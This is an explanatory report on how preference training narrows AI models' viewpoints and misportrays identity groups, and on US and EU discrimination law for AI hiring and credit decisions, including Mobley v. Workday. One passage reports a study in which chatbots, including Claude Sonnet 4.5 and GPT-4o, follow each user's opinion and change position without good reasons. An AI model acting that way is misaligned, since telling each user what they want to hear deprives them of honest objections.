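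The two teams also disagree about the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues described two main clusters of answers, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues found one dominant idea and many rare ones. In a sample of the original answers, 90.2% compared time to a river and 3.3% to weaving. Among answers from 15 newer models, 80.5% compared time to a river. These figures correct the two-cluster description but still show that the answers were highly concentrated. Neither team asked people to write a metaphor, so nobody knows how much more varied human answers would be.

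Another of Jiang and colleagues' results bears more directly on minority viewpoints than the shortage of metaphors does. They collected 31,250 human judgements of answers, with 25 people judging each item, and compared them with reward models' scores. The scores matched people's average ratings less well where people disagreed. Part of that drop is unavoidable, because an average of 25 conflicting ratings is less precise. But a reward model that scores two equally popular answers differently will still push the language model towards one of them.

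This evidence doesn't establish how much of the narrowing comes from pooled preferences. Jiang and colleagues don't identify a cause, but mention shared training data and text written by other models as possibilities. The mathematics shows what optimisation can do, and the experiment with simulated raters shows a reward model failing a minority, but neither measures the effect in a commercial chatbot. That would require comparing the chatbot's answers before and after each stage of training, which outsiders can seldom do.

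### When a model speaks for a group

Some companies sell simulated survey respondents, which are language models told to answer as, say, a Black woman or a person in their twenties. If models lose the variety within a group, these surveys will too. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested this in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, with 3,200 people, 16 identities and four models from 2023. Some participants answered as themselves, and others as they imagined a member of another group would.

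For several groups, the models' answers were more like outsiders' imitations of the group than like answers from its members. When the models were asked what it is like to have a particular identity in America, their answers were significantly closer to the imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. The comparisons covered four models and six measures of similarity. When GPT-4 gave a visually impaired person's view on immigration, it mentioned being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border. The effect mostly disappeared in tasks such as judging whether a message was offensive, where identity made little difference to people's answers.

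The models also made groups look more uniform than they are. For example, their answers about being non-binary often described how hard it is to have one's pronouns ignored, while non-binary people mentioned that they differ in the pronouns they use and disagree about who counts as non-binary. Across 100 answers to a question, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 typically used only three of the five possible ratings.

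Simple fixes helped a little. Prompting the model with a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "Black man" usually brought its answers closer to what Black participants wrote. Raising the temperature added variety, but GPT-4 began to write nonsense before it matched the variety of human answers.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson blame pretraining for both faults. Online text rarely identifies its author's group, so a model learns about a group partly from what outsiders write. Training to predict the next word also rewards the most likely answer. One of the four models had been trained on conversations from which its makers had removed moralising answers, and its answers were also less varied than people's. Changing how developers pool preferences would therefore not be enough to make simulated respondents reliable.

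### Training on several groups' preferences

One response is to keep the groups separate during training. MaxMin-RLHF, a method from Chakraborty and colleagues, sorts raters into clusters by their choices and fits a reward model to each cluster. It then repeatedly trains the language model to raise the reward for whichever cluster currently has the lowest. This applies the rule described earlier for groups with the highest loss. The developer doesn't need to record raters' race or religion but must choose the number of clusters.

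Chakraborty and colleagues compared the resulting models with the original model on 50 prompts, using GPT-4 as the judge. Averaged over three pairs of groups, the minority preferred the MaxMin model's answers to the original's 57% of the time, but preferred those of a model trained with a single reward only 45% of the time when the majority had ten times as many raters. MaxMin training did not make the results worse for the majority. A single reward trained on equal numbers of raters from both groups reached 53% for the minority, so balancing the raters achieved much of the gain.

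The groups in one of the tests wanted positive and concise answers, and an answer can be both, but no answer can satisfy both sides of a disagreement about assisted dying. If each group values only its own answer, MaxMin gives each answer half the time, even if one group has 99% of the people. That protects minorities strongly, but it also presents a fringe opinion as often as one that almost everybody shares.

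Some rules for combining rewards are gentler. Suppose answer X scores 0.9 with one group and 0.3 with another, and answer Y scores 0.6 and 0.5. Averaging the scores favours X, while comparing the lowest scores favours Y. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, tested these rules along with an adaptive one that gives more weight to groups the model has served badly so far. They trained a small model from Google to predict how people in different countries had answered the international survey questions. The adaptive rule gave countries nearly equal scores, with a fairness index of about 0.99 out of 1 on two of the measures, and kept overall accuracy competitive. However, the index measures only equality, so it would also be 1 if the model predicted every country's opinions equally badly.

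Developers can also try to detect disagreement among raters. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each answer a range of scores instead of a single number. They tested these models on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with no labels showing which was which. The text explained 0.89 and 0.77 of the variation in scores for the two kinds of rating alone, and 0.53 for the mixture. A low figure could be a sign that raters are applying different standards, but a developer could not tell from it who those raters are or which standard is better.

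### Showing several views, or one on request

Pluralistic alignment means training or designing models to represent several reasonable views instead of one average view. Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three forms of it in 2024. First, a model can describe the range of reasonable opinions in one answer, which they call Overton pluralism. Second, it can be steerable, meaning that it adopts a particular perspective when asked. Third, its answers can match the distribution of opinion in a population.

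Matching the distribution of views in a population suits a simulated survey better than a conversation. It keeps minority views in a model's overall output but may not help any one user much. If a model supports a policy in 70% of its answers and opposes it in 30%, each person who asks once gets only one side, chosen by chance.

A single answer that sets out several views avoids this problem, provided the model can tell the views apart. Nie and colleagues tested this with passages on 100 disputed topics, based on arguments from a debating website. Leading models tended to count more opinions than a passage contained and misread passages that conceded a point before rejecting it. A model with these faults could present two wordings of one opinion as a debate, or attribute a view to someone who had mentioned it only to dismiss it.

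Steering has the strongest experimental results. Zhang and colleagues' models learned to favour traditional or secular values when their training data contained both. Changing the prompt is much cheaper than retraining a model, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that it reliably made answers more varied. But users have to know that another view exists before they can ask for it, and a model asked to speak for a group may produce a caricature, as happened with the simulated respondents.

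Personalised models learn each user's preferences, which removes the need to ask for them. In Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's analysis, 12% of people requested some form of customisation and about 1% opposed it. The Community Alignment dataset should help researchers develop personalisation methods, because half of its raters completed at least 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM. The dataset does not show that personalised models serve minorities better.

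Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, warn that adapting to users can undermine the goal of representing diverse views. Raters tend to reward agreement, so assistants learn to agree with whoever is talking to them. If a chatbot supports assisted dying with one user and opposes it with the next, it looks balanced overall, but neither user hears a serious objection. In a small test on disputed questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o tended to follow the user's opinion and seldom had good reasons when they changed position. Vishwarupe and colleagues want models to point out disagreement and to change position only in response to an argument or new evidence.

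### Whether every viewpoint deserves a place

Some minority opinions are false, and others would hurt people if a chatbot promoted them. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that developers should stop treating existing preferences as the goal, whether they come from a majority or many groups. People say they want accurate and honest answers, but they reward flattery and confident mistakes. In places where bribery is normal, a model that followed local preferences might help users pay bribes.

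Kazeev and Phan propose that developers aim for competent models, within fixed limits of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. Developers would test accuracy against real outcomes, such as by scoring a model's forecasts, instead of asking raters whether an answer sounded right. Answers could still reflect different values within those limits. A model could explain both sides of a dispute about taxes, but it could not call a safe vaccine dangerous just because the user's community believes it is.

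This argument counts against ordinary RLHF as much as against pluralism. Pooled training removes opinions for being unpopular, so it discards correct minority views as easily as mistaken ones and keeps popular misconceptions.

Pluralists can also reply that they never proposed to represent every view. Overton pluralism covers only reasonable views, and Kazeev and Phan acknowledge that the leading proposals include limits. The disagreement is mainly about priority and about who sets the limits. Limits are hard to agree on. Guardrails were among the few features that some of Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's respondents requested and others rejected, with 65% of those who mentioned them in favour and 23% against. Some saw guardrails as protection from harm, and others saw them as censorship. Vishwarupe and colleagues admit the same difficulty in their own proposal, since someone has to decide which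 reasons count as good.

Lawfulness is the hardest of the proposed limits to apply everywhere. Kazeev and Phan accept that some laws are unjust and that some governments require models to endorse particular claims. A developer operating under such a law may have to either give up honesty or leave the country.

Accuracy is a firmer standard and settles many disputes about facts, but it can't settle value questions such as whether assisted dying should be legal. Two different answers can also both be accurate, as in Chua and colleagues' example of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Sabah and Sarawak joined it to form Malaysia in 1963. A reward model that has learned to score 1957 higher will teach a chatbot to leave out 1963, the date that matters more to many people in those two states.

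## What discrimination law requires of AI decisions

Discrimination law mostly concerns decisions about jobs, loans, housing and public services, so it applies much more easily to a biased hiring shortlist than to a chatbot's one-sided answer. In the United States, a rejected applicant can claim disparate treatment, which normally requires proof that someone meant to treat people differently, or disparate impact, which doesn't require proof of intent. Disparate impact matters more for AI because a program can score people lower based on proxies for protected traits that neither its developer nor its user has noticed.

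### The three steps of a disparate-impact claim

The US Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in 1971, in a case about a power company that required diplomas and test scores for jobs that people without them already did well. In 1991, Congress wrote the idea into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main employment discrimination statute.

A claim under Title VII begins with a disparity. The applicant must show that a particular practice selects one group less often than another. Suppose a screening program passes 60% of men and 40% of women:

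40% ÷ 60% = 0.67

Guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978 treat a ratio below four-fifths as a sign of adverse impact. This program's ratio is below that threshold, and the program would have to pass at least 48% of women to meet it.

The four-fifths rule is only a rough guide, and courts also consider whether chance could explain the gap. If a program selects six of ten men and four of ten women, the ratio of 0.67 fails the rule, but a fair program would produce a gap at least that wide about two times in three. Selection rates of 50% and 45% give a ratio of 0.9, which satisfies the rule, but with 10,000 people in each group, chance would almost never produce that gap.

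If the applicant proves a disparity, the employer must show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. An employer would struggle to show this for a program that only predicts the ratings of biased supervisors, however accurate it is, or for a chatbot whose rankings nobody had tested.

An applicant can still win at the third step by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, which is a practice that would meet the employer's needs with a smaller disparity but that the employer refuses to adopt. This step matters for AI because developers can usually train many equally accurate models from the same records, and some of them may produce smaller disparities.

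| | Model A: men | Model A: women | Model B: men | Model B: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified and selected | 45 | 35 | 41 | 39 |
| Unqualified but selected | 15 | 5 | 11 | 9 |
| Qualified but rejected | 5 | 15 | 9 | 11 |
| Unqualified and rejected | 35 | 45 | 39 | 41 |
| Selection rate | 60% | 40% | 52% | 48% |

Each model selects 100 of the 200 people and makes 40 mistakes, so both are 80% accurate. But model A's mistakes favour men, while model B's are more evenly spread and give a ratio of 0.92. An employer using model A would struggle to explain why it needs that model instead of model B.

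Models of similar accuracy can produce different results for many applicants, as they did in Lee and colleagues' admissions experiment, partly because training involves arbitrary choices such as the random numbers it starts from. Changing what a model predicts can also provide an alternative, as when Obermeyer and colleagues replaced cost with chronic conditions.

The applicant has to prove that the alternative exists, but the employer or its vendor usually holds the data and the model. A developer could search for alternatives much more easily than an applicant, by training several versions and comparing their selection rates. It should then test its choice on fresh records, because the version with the smallest gap out of dozens may have come out best partly by chance.

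### When a correction becomes disparate treatment

An employer cannot lower the cut-off for women to remove the gap. Since 1991 Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust scores or use different cut-offs on employment tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. American employers therefore mostly cannot use the group-specific cut-offs described earlier in hiring, even if those cut-offs equalise errors.

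Discarding test results can also be unlawful. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters after white candidates did better than Black candidates. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. The Court added that employers may consider how to make a test fair to everyone before they give it.

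Choosing model B before anyone applies looks more like designing a fair test than changing its results, since B scores everyone by the same rule. The counter-argument is that an employer who picks a model for its racial results is still making a choice because of race. The Supreme Court has not decided which view applies to algorithms. The legal risk is lower if the developer makes a change that is justified on other grounds, such as correcting a badly chosen prediction target.

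These rules also protect majority groups. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court held that members of a majority group do not need more evidence than other plaintiffs to bring a claim. An employer could therefore face claims from white or male applicants if it used one of the recent language models that favour Black or female names.

### Mobley v. Workday

An important American test of these rules is a lawsuit against Workday, whose hiring software more than 11,500 organisations use. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and was rejected every time, once less than an hour after applying at 12:55 a.m. He alleges that the software reflects employers' biases and was trained on biased data (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California,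 *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, 2024).

Workday calls the claims false. It told Reuters that its tools assess only qualifications and do not make hiring decisions (*Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, Claims Journal, 2026).

Mobley's rejections alone are weak evidence of bias. Dayton's BIN 1340's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' figures of more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and more than 27 million job offers. If every application had the average chance of success implied by these figures, about one person in 2,700 would fail 100 times in a row. Among millions of applicants, many would fail this often by chance, and some people's chances are lower than average for reasons unrelated to discrimination.

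The court has so far decided which claims may go ahead, but not whether they are true.

| Issue | What the court has decided |
|---|---|
| Whether a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent | Yes, if the allegations are true (July 2024) |
| Intentional discrimination | Dismissed (July 2024) |
| A joint action by older applicants | Preliminary approval (May 2025) |
| Whether applicants can claim disparate impact by age | Yes (March 2026) |
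| Access to Workday's bias tests | Refused (May 2026) |
| California claims by applicants living elsewhere | Allowed (June 2026) |
| Use of proxies for disability, such as gaps in employment | Allowed (June 2026) |
| Bias against Asian American applicants | Dismissed on procedural grounds (June 2026) |
| Whether the software discriminates | Not decided |

Federal employment statutes define an employer to include its agents. In the 2024 decision, Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could be an agent if employers had delegated to it the job of rejecting or advancing candidates. She described a hypothetical vendor that secretly programs its tool to reject everyone from historically Black colleges. If agents could not be liable, it appeared that nobody would be liable for this intentional discrimination, because the employer would not know about it. But Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional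 discrimination because he had not plausibly alleged that Workday meant its tools to discriminate (Law and the Workplace, 2024).

In the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), Lin let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 and over that they could join the age claim. Workday objected that employers use its features differently and that applicants' qualifications vary. Lin replied that all the applicants allegedly had to compete on unequal terms because of the same recommendation system. At this stage Mobley needed only substantial allegations, so the order did not weigh the evidence that the system was biased.

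Workday then argued that the federal age discrimination statute does not let job applicants claim disparate impact. Judge Lin rejected that argument in March 2026. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, considers it weak, but two federal appeals courts in other regions have accepted it. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, Lin refused in July to let Workday appeal her ruling immediately. A later appeal could still end the federal age claim.

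The plaintiffs have struggled to get the evidence that the first step requires. In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood describe a May 2026 ruling that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias tests. Workday's lawyers had chosen the data for the tests and used the results to give legal advice. The court also held that Workday did not control its customers' applicant data, although some customers had told the plaintiffs to get that data from Workday. But it ordered Workday to hand over official reports about its own workforce, because Workday uses the same tools.

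Maatman and colleagues advise companies to have lawyers direct their bias testing so that it stays confidential. This protects companies that look for problems and may encourage more testing. But it also lets a company tell customers that it tests for bias while withholding the results from people who believe the software rejected them unfairly.

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked Lin to break up the age action, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of these people. It says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and gave no opinion on causation. It also says the plaintiffs reported the same results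 for 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as for nearly 500 that had not.

The comparison of employers is a reasonable challenge to the claim that the software caused these rejections, but it cannot show that the software is fair, because it covers only the plaintiffs' own accounts. A proper test would compare how often the software recommended similarly qualified applicants of different ages. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

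### The federal retreat from disparate impact

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, supported Mobley early in the case. In April 2025 President Trump directed the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The EEOC's guidance on measuring adverse impact from hiring algorithms has also been withdrawn.

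The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) then changed Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The new rule took effect on 21 July 2026 and removed disparate impact from the regulation, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit and restricted special-purpose credit programmes, which lenders use to help disadvantaged groups. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed.

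The CFPB relies on the wording of the statute, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other attributes. KPMG (2026) reports that the CFPB concluded this phrase does not cover the effects of an action. The executive order also makes the policy argument that fear of liability pushes businesses to consider race and balance their results instead of judging people on merit.

The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued on 29 October 2026 to overturn the changes. They argue that disparate impact blocks only policies without a legitimate business justification (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Their lawyers add that credit discrimination persists in disguised forms in AI products. NCLC, a consumer law centre involved in the suit, also describes a separate case in the District of Columbia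 that seeks to cancel the rule.

The government's policy argument is strongest where a business can close a gap only by treating people differently because of race, and weaker where the business could switch to an equally accurate model with a smaller gap. Courts do not have to accept the CFPB's reading of the statute, because the Supreme Court ended judges' duty to defer to agencies in 2024. Workday relied on the same decision when it urged Lin to disregard the EEOC's view of the age statute. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* says it is unclear whether courts will agree with the CFPB.

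Berry (2026) reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission, which polices many nonbank lenders, also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August 2026.

These steps leave the statutes in place, so job applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII, even if the EEOC declines to act on their complaint. People can also still bring such claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and under many state laws, as Mondaq notes. The law is least certain for other credit, such as car loans and credit cards, where a borrower would have to persuade a court that the CFPB has misread the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

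The retreat still matters because few individuals can do an agency's work. Many applicants never learn that an employer used AI, and the Workday plaintiffs have been in court for more than three years without obtaining the main data they need.

### State laws and the replacement of Colorado's act

Some states have moved in the opposite direction. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect on protected groups. A Connecticut law in force since October 2026 stops employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). New York City requires employers to commission yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools and publish the results, with penalties of up to $1,500 per violation. However, the state comptroller criticised the city's enforcement in a December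 2025 audit, so the requirement may have little effect in practice.

That same month, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws that his administration considers burdensome. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding. The order singled out Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", on the grounds that the ban might force models to produce false results to avoid differences between groups. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so these laws stand unless the task force wins in court or Congress acts.

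Colorado's 2024 act was the broadest of the state laws. It required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in areas such as jobs, loans and housing. Users also had to assess each system's impact, tell people about it and explain unfavourable decisions. The state postponed the act and then replaced it with SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

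The replacement drops the duty of reasonable care and the compulsory impact assessments. It keeps duties to individuals, including notice, an explanation of an unfavourable decision, and a chance to correct wrong data and ask for human review. These rights help someone whose record contains a mistake but do much less about a gap between groups, which no single applicant or reviewer can see. Colorado's ordinary discrimination law still applies, but victims have to prove discrimination that an impact assessment might have revealed.

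### Indirect discrimination and the EU AI Act

In European Union (EU) law, the equivalent of disparate impact is called indirect discrimination. It occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way of achieving it. The necessity test includes much of the American third step, since a rule is hard to call necessary if a less harmful one would work as well. The Dutch scoring rule for student-grant checks is an example of indirect discrimination.

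EU law also gives claimants some help in challenging secret systems. If they establish facts that suggest discrimination, the other side must prove there was none. In *Danfoss* (1989), the EU's Court of Justice considered a pay system so opaque that women could not tell why they earned less. Once they showed that women's average pay was lower than men's, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. Someone rejected by a secret algorithm could use the same reasoning but would need figures for a group of applicants, which a single person rarely has.

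Legal protection varies by attribute and setting. EU rules on race cover employment, education, housing and other services. The rules on age, disability, religion and sexual orientation cover only employment and training, although national laws often go further.

The AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone complains. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and decisions about public benefits. Developers of these systems must use data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, and must look for and correct biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. They may process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when strictly necessary to find and correct these biases, which makes it easier to measure gaps between groups.

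Representative data will not correct biased labels, so developers also have to examine what the model is trained to predict. The Act also requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system, override it and stay aware of automation bias. Wilson and colleagues' experiment with CV screeners suggests that awareness may not be enough.

These duties do not yet apply. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. They will apply to high-risk AI in regulated products from August 2028. Supporters presented the change as simplification, but Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the simplification more cosmetic than real. Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the delay doesn't fix this. The delay also leaves people assessed by these systems relying for longer on indirect discrimination claims,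 which they can bring only after the harm has happened.

### Harms that the law hardly reaches

Discrimination law is usually applied to one employer at a time, so it can miss exclusion across a market. Suppose ten employers use identical copies of a program that passes 60% of men and 51% of women. The women's pass rate is 85% of the men's, which satisfies the four-fifths rule at every employer, yet 49% of women and 40% of men are rejected by all ten. The Workday case is unusual because the plaintiffs treat a vendor's system as one practice affecting applicants to many employers.

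The law also gives limited protection against technology that works badly for one group. A customer in the EU could argue that a voice service discriminates indirectly if it misunderstands an ethnic group's accent. US federal law on racial discrimination in shops and contracts generally requires proof of intent, and a high error rate does not prove intent.

Discrimination law applies less readily to stereotyped pictures and stories than to AI decisions. If an image generator draws every judge as a man, no particular woman has an obvious claim. Some adverts are an exception. American law forbids job and housing adverts that indicate a preference for one group, and the EU's Court of Justice held in 2008 that an employer discriminated by announcing that it would not hire immigrants, even though no victim had been identified. Both rules concern access to things such as jobs or homes. A general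 American law against stereotyped output would also face serious free-speech objections.

Neglected viewpoints have even less protection. US federal employment law does not prohibit private companies from discriminating over political opinions, and EU employment law protects religion or belief but not every view. Even people whose beliefs are protected usually have no legal claim when a chatbot leaves those beliefs out of an answer, because the omission has not denied them a job or service.

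Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI" is the closest thing to a rule on viewpoints. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The order uses diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of ideology, and critics regard that choice as taking a side. It covers only what the government buys and gives ordinary users no right to complain. Neutrality also would not guarantee that minority viewpoints are included, since a chatbot could stay neutral on assisted dying by refusing to discuss it.
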